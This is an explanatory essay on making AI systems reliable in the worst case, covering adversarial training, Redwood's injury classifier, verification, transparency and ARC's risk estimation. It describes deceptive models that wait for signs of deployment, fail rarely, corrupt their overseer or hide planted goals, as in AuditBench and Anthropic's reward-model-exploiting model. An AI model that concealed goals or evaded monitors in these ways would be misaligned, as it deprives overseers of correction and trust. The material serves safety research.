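Finding a dangerous input is useless if the oracle doesn't recognise the resulting behaviour as dangerous. A person can judge a weak system's behaviour, but a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless. When the tram daemon reports an interest rate of 4.5 per cent instead of 3, a person with no other source of information has no reason to object.

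Christiano therefore wanted the oracle to be a team of people and AIs that was more competent than the model in training and had a good solution to informed oversight. In iterated amplification, this team would be a human and several copies of the previous model. The developers would then have the definite goal of training a model that never gives an answer its overseer would consider catastrophically bad.

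He thought AI safety researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined trying to control a model much smarter than its overseer. His plan would avoid this, as long as no daemon had survived from an earlier round.

### Redwood's injury experiment

Redwood carried out the first direct test of this approach, in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. The new sentence could contain anything except a new physical injury to a character, which stood in for a catastrophe.

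The researchers chose injuries because people can usually recognise them but no simple program can. One language model wrote possible sentences, and a smaller one, the classifier, estimated the probability that each contained an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and tried another. A reader of Christiano's essay had suggested a similar scheme, in which an agent learns to predict the oracle's verdict and uses its prediction when there is no time to ask the oracle.

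The stories were fan fiction. An early sorting mistake meant that a large share were about Alex Rider, a teenage spy, so the violence in the classifier's data was of a fairly specific kind.

The first classifier trained on 166,210 labelled examples. The researchers then attacked it in three ways and trained new versions on the results:

- Contractors wrote stories that contained an injury but received a low score from the classifier. This produced 1,492 examples for training.
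- GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, reworded successful attacks. People checked the versions that got past the classifier, which added 12,514 examples.
- Contractors rewrote violent passages with a special tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, with the most effective at the top of the list. This added another 4,904 examples.

To measure progress, the researchers counted the injuries that the classifier missed in ordinary stories and timed how long contractors took to fool it:

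| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary text, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The failure rate on ordinary text was very low, mainly because the threshold was strict. The system rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2 per cent estimated chance of containing an injury, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. Adversarial training did not contribute to the low rate, since the first classifier did equally well. The filtering hardly affected the quality of the stories, and people preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49 per cent of the time.

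Being this strict would probably hurt performance more on other tasks than on story writing. A story can continue in many equally good ways, so the system can discard most of its ideas and still have a good one left. A Go player who had to reject half of all possible moves would often reject the only good one.

After adversarial training, contractors took about twice as long to fool the classifier, with or without the tool. The final classifier caught most of the attacks designed for earlier versions, while attacks designed for the final one usually worked on the earlier versions too. This suggests that training repaired some weaknesses without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder. In a sample of ten attacks on the first classifier, the worst revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst of ten against the final classifier only implied that somebody's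 father was dead.

Christiano had wanted each round of security amplification to multiply the difficulty of an attack, and doubling it is a start. But if every round doubled the difficulty, it would take 15 rounds to raise the time an attack requires from 13 minutes to nearly ten months of continuous work. A critic suspected that the first doubling was much easier to achieve than later ones would be.

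### What the researchers made of it

Redwood announced the results in a fairly positive tone and later regretted it. In September 2022 Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the work had fallen well short of its aim, which was to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. Adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on random examples nor removed the worst failures.

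One of Ziegler's colleagues later used the tool to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by odd phrases about patrol vehicles and boats. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury, low enough for the system to accept it. The attack took about 40 minutes to find.

A reader found that GPT-3 recognised this injury when asked to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood answered that this wasn't surprising, because the attack had been built for a different model. To compare the two models fairly, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with similar tools and see how long that took.

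Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured improvement may have come from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks rather than getting better at recognising injuries. The contractors tended to repeat the same tricks, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. More frequent updates would have stopped those tricks from working and forced the contractors to try something else.

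The classifier also had little training on the blatant injuries that mattered most, because the researchers had asked contractors to write passages that contained an injury but scored as low as possible. The contractors therefore wrote mostly borderline cases.

A larger model would probably have done better, but Ziegler thought using one would have taught the team little about alignment. The classifier usually failed because it didn't understand a passage, which makes those failures benign in Christiano's sense. The catastrophes that worried Redwood, such as an AI hacking into its own data centre and feeding false information to the operators, require skill and can't happen by accident. Ziegler thought such behaviour might be easier to train away, since the model only has to refrain from something difficult. He would have preferred a task in which a weak model almost never fails and a capable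 one fails only because it understands what it is doing.

He took the project as evidence that nobody should expect to achieve this kind of reliability easily. He didn't think it proved that adversarial training can't work, because the team had made too many avoidable mistakes.

### Waiting for a signal or failing at random

In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler told AXRP host Daniel Filan that he thought Redwood's two measures were relevant to models with hidden goals, even though the classifier had none. A deceptive model could wait for a clear sign that training was over, and the time contractors needed to find a failure roughly measures how hard such a sign is to find. Or the model could misbehave at random, so rarely that nobody would notice during training, in which case the relevant measure is the failure rate on ordinary text.

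Suppose a model misbehaves once in ten million answers. If it gives a million answers during training, it has about a 90 per cent chance of never misbehaving in that time. If it then gives a hundred million answers after release, it will misbehave about ten times. A test like Redwood's, with 100,033 examples, would almost certainly find nothing wrong. Asking people to label enough random examples to catch such a model would be very expensive, so developers need better ways to estimate rare failures.

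Filan suggested that a model might also steer the world into a situation unlike anything in its training and misbehave once it got there. Ziegler replied that the overseer should treat the steering itself as unacceptable. Because the oracle sees the whole transcript, the adversarial game could in principle catch the steering, but only if the early steps look suspicious to the overseer.

### Letting models attack each other

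Human testers are slow, so it would be useful to train the adversary too, as Christiano had proposed. Redwood tried to train a language model to attack its classifier but didn't succeed. One difficulty was that somebody still had to check whether a reworded passage contained an injury. If a program could have done this reliably, the researchers could have used it as the classifier.

Ziegler also doubted that an adversary could reliably find failures if it started from the same model as its opponent. If the adversary can detect that a passage contains an injury, the classifier should be able to learn to do so from the same data. Filan objected that the adversary's attempts produce new examples for people to label, so the classifier gets more data. Ziegler accepted this and thought an automated adversary could be a good way to find the examples that people should look at.

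Recent work has developed the game further. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), one language model writes attacks, a second learns to resist them and a third judges the results. The judge's scores are the defender's reward, so the judge fills the role of Christiano's oracle. The judge is also being trained, on labels decided by a majority vote among several experts. This setup is much faster than Redwood's, but a behaviour that the judge wrongly rates as harmless can survive any number of rounds. *GPT-Red* (2026) also uses self-play to automate red teaming on a large scale.

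Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence they tested, and showed that a defence isn't necessarily secure because it has faced more attacks. Their method is much closer to Christiano's standard than testing against a fixed list of old attacks, since he cared about what a determined adversary could find. But most of their attacks came from outsiders trying to trick a model that had no hidden goal, so we can't infer from the result how well adversarial training would work against a daemon.

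Researchers found in 2024 that adversarial training can leave a hidden behaviour in place when somebody has deliberately planted it in a model. It can even teach a model to hide such a behaviour better. The researchers behind *AuditBench* (2026) did this on purpose, to create models on which others could practise detecting hidden behaviours:

1. They wrote prompts designed to make a model admit its hidden behaviour, including direct questions, role-play and tricks.
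2. A classifier scored each reply from 1 to 10 according to how much it confessed.
3. In one version of the procedure, if the score was 7 or more, the system rewrote the reply to remove the admission and kept the rest.
4. The model trained on the results, together with 1,000 examples of the hidden behaviour so that it wouldn't forget it.

The procedure resembles Christiano's game, except that it treats a confession as the catastrophe. The researchers deliberately preserved the hidden behaviour, so their work doesn't show that ordinary adversarial training would produce concealment by accident. But a developer who can judge only what a model says about itself might reward honest reform and successful concealment equally. To distinguish them, the developer needs to know why the model gave its answer.

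Google DeepMind still combines better oversight with training on difficult inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the first part amplified oversight. It reduces hard questions to ones that people can supervise, aiming to judge an AI's output as well as a person could who understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to think. The second part, robust training, uses those judgements to train the model on a wider range of inputs, because a model that behaves well in familiar situations may behave badly in new ones.

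This is close to the division of labour Christiano proposed. DeepMind's techniques for robust training include automated adversarial training, active learning (choosing the most informative examples to label) and further training after deployment. Training after deployment can correct mistakes that testers missed, but only after they have happened, and a catastrophe in Christiano's sense must not happen even once.

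## Can verification or transparency give stronger assurance?

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that somebody finds. In February 2018 Christiano considered two further ways to prevent catastrophic behaviour. Verification tries to prove that no input will make a model behave badly. Transparency means examining the model's internal reasoning in the hope of learning when it would turn malign. Christiano wanted to explain why he thought worst-case guarantees might be achievable, though he didn't work in either field and wasn't proposing anything new.

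### Proving that no bad input exists

Researchers can already prove some things about small neural networks. For example, they can prove that no slight change to the pixels of a particular image will change the label the network gives it. Christiano saw two obstacles to proving that a powerful model will never cause a catastrophe.

One obstacle to verification is complexity. A proof has to cover every possible input, and the parts of a large network interact in too many ways to check one by one. Christiano thought this might be manageable because developers can train a model to be easy to verify, and they only need to prove a property that a good model satisfies by a wide margin. For example, it is easier to prove that a car stays below 100 miles an hour if it never goes above 30.

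The other obstacle is the lack of a specification, an exact statement of what to prove. "The label doesn't change" is easy to write as mathematics, but "the model never does anything catastrophic" isn't. Christiano said this looked more like an unfixable problem, then suggested three ways round it:

- Developers could train a model of the overseer and use its judgements as the specification. Somebody then has to trust that model, but it never has to run in everyday use, so it can be very slow. Verification would turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one.
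- Amplification could pass trust from one round to the next. If developers have a trusted model of one person, they also have a trusted model of a group of such people, which they can use to verify the next distilled model. They would still have to trust the first model, but it could be weak or answer only a narrow range of questions. It might even start from simple explicit rules instead of a human.
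- An adversary with extra powers could take the place of a written specification.

He didn't consider any of these satisfactory on its own.

Shah said that most verification methods assume they can consult the specification quickly and without limit, whereas consulting a careful overseer takes a lot of resources. Christiano replied that running the specification would take only somewhat more resources than running the model, so verification would also take only somewhat more. Shah then argued that a worst-case guarantee takes orders of magnitude more consultations than training does, and that this ratio grows with the complexity of the environment. Christiano wasn't sure this was true in general. He suggested that avoiding catastrophe may be easy, in the sense that even a random model does it, while the model's actual task takes up nearly all its capacity. Verifying the easy part might then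 not require many more resources. Shah agreed that his argument didn't show a clear obstruction.

### An adversary with extra powers

A small example shows how a stronger adversary can make a proof shorter. Suppose a model controls a pump in the tram tunnel. Water flows in at *r* litres per second, where *r* is between 0 and 10, and the model sets the pump to remove *p* = *r* + 1 litres per second. The overseer would object if inflow exceeded outflow by more than 2 litres per second, so the adversary wins if it can make *r* − *p* greater than 2.

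An ordinary adversary tries one value of *r* after another and always gets −1. This proves nothing about the infinitely many values it hasn't tried.

If the adversary can choose *r* and *p* separately, from the ranges they can take, it picks *r* = 10 and *p* = 1, which gives *r* − *p* = 9. This is a false alarm, since the model would never pump so slowly in such a flood. To prevent it, we can divide the range of *r* into ten equal pieces and let the adversary mismatch the two numbers only within a piece. If *r* is between 9 and 10, *p* is between 10 and 11, so the adversary can reach at most 10 − 10 = 0. The other nine pieces give the same result, so ten checks cover every possible flow of water. Because the adversary fails even when it can mismatch *r* and *p* in this way, no real input can be bad.

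Christiano suggested thinking of all verification this way. Without the extra freedom, the only certificate of safety is a list of every input, which is far too long. The right kind of freedom makes the certificate much shorter, but too much produces false alarms. Dividing everything into pieces also becomes impractical as the system grows. Dividing each of 100 separate flows of water into ten pieces, for example, gives 10¹⁰⁰ combinations to check.

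In the pump example, the overseer's objection is a formula. Christiano suggested replacing the formula with whatever checker the developers already have, extended to the impossible situations that the adversary can now describe. If the checker is a neural network, the developers can pass ranges of numbers through its arithmetic, as we did with the pump. If it is a group of people and models, the group would somehow have to judge a situation in which the flow and the pump speed have no definite values. Christiano acknowledged that the result would no longer be a traditional proof and would have "a subtle statistical interpretation". It would also inherit any mistakes in the checker.

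### Machinery that training has already used

Christiano illustrated transparency with a story in which human evolution is part of an alien project to train a mathematician. The aliens take some people out of their simulated world and give them problems to solve. If the aliens can test only behaviour, they may conclude that humans faithfully solve whatever problem they receive, especially after a few generations of removing everyone who didn't. If they could look inside people's heads, they might find that humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

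He called the example exotic and somewhat implausible, but thought something similar would happen in ordinary training. His argument has four steps:

1. A malign failure takes intelligence, because the model has to be good at doing something harmful.
2. Training is the only thing that makes any part of the model intelligent, and it works by improving performance on the training data.
3. A part of the model that never, or hardly ever, does anything during training therefore can't be intelligent.
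4. So a malign failure has to use machinery that already runs during training, where different conditions lead it to behave well.

If this is right, inspectors can study what a model does on its training data, where the malign machinery is already running, instead of working out what it would do on every conceivable input. Benign failures are harder to predict this way, because a model doesn't need any special machinery to be confused by a strange input. Christiano warned that the whole discussion was "extremely subtle" and very easy to get wrong.

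Shah thought the argument assumed that an AI won't generalise well beyond its training data, and he wasn't confident of that. Christiano said he hadn't meant to assume it. He meant that a model can be intelligent in a completely new situation, but only by using abilities it developed in training. Shah found the passage clearer when he reread it. Christiano's clarification doesn't answer Shah's other objection, that nobody can guarantee that transparency tools will show every possible failure in a form people understand. Shah therefore expected the tools to add some safety but not to guarantee it.

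The argument would be most useful against a model with a separate malign part, since inspectors could look for a part that runs constantly without contributing to the answers. It is less useful if the model has one general ability to plan, which it could use for either a tram timetable or a fraud. Inspectors would learn nothing from finding that ability at work during training. The tram daemon from earlier sections falls between these two cases. It checks the date on every question, but a faithful model must read it too, because interest rates change. Inspectors would have to notice that the daemon uses the date for a second purpose. One questioner suggested to Christiano that a model could hide 1 per cent of its thinking in so many ways that only a complete understanding of the model would expose it.

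Christiano agreed that deeply understanding a model probably requires being much smarter than it is, and he again relied on amplification to provide an overseer that smart. Researchers could then develop their tools on models that do things people can do, and these might remain useful as the models improved.

### When training silences the alarm

If inspectors see a malign thought, the obvious response is to train the model not to have it. Christiano warned that after many rounds of this, the only failures left might be those the developers couldn't understand.

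Suppose that out of every 1,000 models a training method would produce, 900 are faithful, 90 are malign in a way inspectors can see, and 10 are malign in a way they can't. If the developers train one model and the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the model is malign is about 1 per cent (10 in 910).

Now suppose the developers retrain any model that fails the inspection until it passes. This might make 60 of the 90 visibly malign models faithful, but teach the other 30 to think in ways that the inspectors don't recognise. The number of malign models would fall from 100 in 1,000 to 40, but all 1,000 would pass the inspection, so a model that passes would have a 4 per cent chance of being malign. The developers would also lose the warning that something was wrong with their method.

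Christiano thought developers should train against such tools only if they had great faith in them. If they had any doubt and discovered even one potential catastrophe, he thought they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Describing an input instead of finding it

Hubinger's 2019 *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* combined transparency with the adversarial game. Its starting example was a daemon that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of a huge number, such as the 617-digit one from the debate research. An adversary can't produce that input but can describe it as "a text that contains the factors". Christiano had called such a description a pseudo-input and proposed to penalise the model for what it would do if it received an input that fit the description. Christiano also saw that the descriptions need limits. "An input that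 makes the model want to kill everyone" describes a catastrophe by definition, so no model could pass that test.

Hubinger replaced these limits with probabilities. For any description α, let P(α) be the chance that an input in real use fits the description, and let P(bad | α) be the chance that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. The risk from the model is then roughly the largest value of

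P(α) × P(bad | α)

that the adversary can find. If one input in 10,000 will contain the factors, and the model would then misbehave nine times in ten, the penalty is 0.00009. The unfair description does no harm under this rule unless such inputs are actually likely to occur.

An amplified version of the model estimates both probabilities. It can't test its estimate on a real example, but it should have any information about triggers that the model has. Hubinger acknowledged that this moves much of the difficulty from the search to the estimate. For example, the adversary could offer the description "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably". The second probability would then be 1, and only the first would need to be estimated.

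The amplified overseer also consists largely of calls to the model it is judging, so a malign model could corrupt its own judge. Hubinger suggested using an older version of the model that the developers already trust. If they have saved 1,024 versions and the latest turns out to be malign, the overseer can use binary search to find where the problem began in ten checks, and training can restart just before that point. This works only if the overseer checks the model before the model can deceive it.

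Even a trustworthy overseer would find some models hard to judge. A model might be honest now but become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. The aliens in Christiano's story could have seen a malign thought, but this model wouldn't have had one yet, so the overseer would have to predict how its thinking might change.

Hubinger concluded that transparency was the central problem. The overseer should be uncertain about a model until it has good reason to be confident, so the scheme needs a model that is both capable and transparent enough to convince the overseer. He thought the scheme had little chance of working if no technique could produce such a model.

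A reader raised Christiano's worry that training a model to satisfy the overseer might just teach it to hide bad behaviour. Hubinger replied that the overseer only has to be right before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, nothing is trying to trick the overseer, and the danger is the ordinary one of training accidentally exploiting its mistakes. He hoped to prevent this by enforcing a simple condition that rules out deception, such as making the model optimise only for its current answer.

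### Estimating a risk that nobody has seen

Hubinger also calculated how little ordinary testing can promise. Suppose a model has behaved well on *n* inputs and we know nothing else about its failure rate, so that every rate seemed equally likely at the start. The chance of at least one failure in the next *m* inputs is then

*m* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

After a million successful tests, the chance of a failure in the next million uses is still about 50 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, the developers would need about 99 times as many successful tests as uses. Even these estimates assume that the model can't distinguish tests from real use.

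The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wants to estimate such risks without observing a failure. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that these estimates could expose a daemon that behaves well in every test. However good the daemon is at recognising tests, it will probably mistake one for real use occasionally. This might happen too rarely to observe, but a faithful model is far less likely to do something catastrophic, because a complicated crime hardly ever happens by accident. Even a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe could therefore distinguish the two models.

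*ARC progress update* (2025) gives a simple example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. Developers would need to run the model on about 10¹⁸ inputs to see one catastrophe. If they know how the conditions combine, they can instead estimate each condition's probability separately with a few million inputs and multiply the results.

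The saving depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If a daemon makes all three occur together, the true risk is one in a million and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10¹². Developers would have to examine the model's workings to learn whether its parts can coordinate in this way.

ARC proposes to track a probability distribution through a neural network instead of individual inputs. The method starts with a description of the likely inputs, such as their average and spread, and calculates the corresponding description for each layer in turn. The description of the last layer gives an estimated probability of a catastrophe. This resembles the proof in the pump example, but it uses probabilities rather than ranges, so it can't guarantee the result.

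ARC doesn't expect people to understand a network well enough to do this by hand. An explanation of how a network works might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, but an algorithm could still use it to calculate the risk.

The approach needs an automatic detector for catastrophic outputs. ARC doesn't yet know how to build a good enough one, so the missing specification that troubled Christiano in 2018 is still a problem.

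### Results on small and untrained networks

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a model's first choice for the next word, or piece of a word, would be one particular rare choice. The models had between one and four layers. Some methods measured the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to more extreme cases. Others used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the rare output, then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are.

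Both kinds of method did better than running the model on random inputs, but importance sampling did best. This was awkward for ARC, because importance sampling has to find bad inputs, and ARC wanted a method that would work even when nobody could find any.

Jacob Hilton explained in an October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, that the team then turned to simpler, untrained networks, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are still random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes how, in 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are basic networks made of successive layers, from their weights, without running them on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's best methods were more accurate than sampling across a very wide range of computing budgets. In some cases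 they needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, but they were often slower in practice because nobody had optimised them for real hardware.

The advantage was even greater for rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as running *N* samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30 per cent. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) compares the method with four alternatives at such low probabilities, and plain sampling came last, behind always answering zero.

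Sampling can be worse than always estimating zero. Suppose the true probability is one in 100 million and we take a million samples. About 99 times in 100, we see no events and estimate zero. The other time, we see one event and estimate one in a million, which is 100 times too high. These occasional large errors make sampling worse on average.

These results are about untrained networks, which have no intelligence to misuse, so they aren't yet evidence about daemons. ARC compares them to the first step of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder second step. Its method assumes that a network's weights are random, and training makes them less random.

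The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the plan, explains why ARC wants to observe the whole training process. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it does. If training could scramble a model in the same way, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless. ARC therefore hopes to record each new piece of structure as training adds it. The researcher says ARC doesn't fully understand this step in even one non-trivial case.

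Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI becomes broadly superhuman and makes its researchers' work obsolete. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple, randomly generated maths problems by running it, but he says he can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

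### Finding a goal that somebody planted

Other researchers have trained hidden goals into modern language models to test whether existing tools can find them. Anthropic published the best-known experiment in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic systems that score an AI's answers during training. They invented 52 flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing them all. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws, and it began to exploit the others as well, apparently because it had learned the general goal of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to reveal this goal.

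Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. The researchers also found that the model would reveal its goal if they had it write the user's side of a conversation, because they had trained it to hide the goal only in its own replies.

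In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent working alone had found the same goal in 13 per cent of its attempts. When the researchers combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

*AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An automated investigator did best with tools that asked a model many varied questions. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but not as much. Models trained more strongly against confessing were harder to investigate, which fits Christiano's warning about training against what one can see.

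These experiments show that people can find a hidden goal in a large model without fully understanding how it works. A goal that arose by accident would probably be harder to find. Marks and colleagues had added documents about the flaws to the training data, but nobody would have written a document about the tram daemon's favourite firm. The auditors also knew there was something to find, so they could keep looking until they found it, whereas auditors of an ordinary model don't know when to stop.

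It is therefore hard to say how much a clean audit should reassure anyone. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is malign, and that an audit never flags a faithful model. If the audit catches three in four malign models, a clean result reduces the chance to about 3 per cent. If it catches only one in five, the chance is still about 8 per cent. Experiments can measure how often auditors find planted goals, but nobody has a collection of naturally malign models on which to measure how often auditors catch those.
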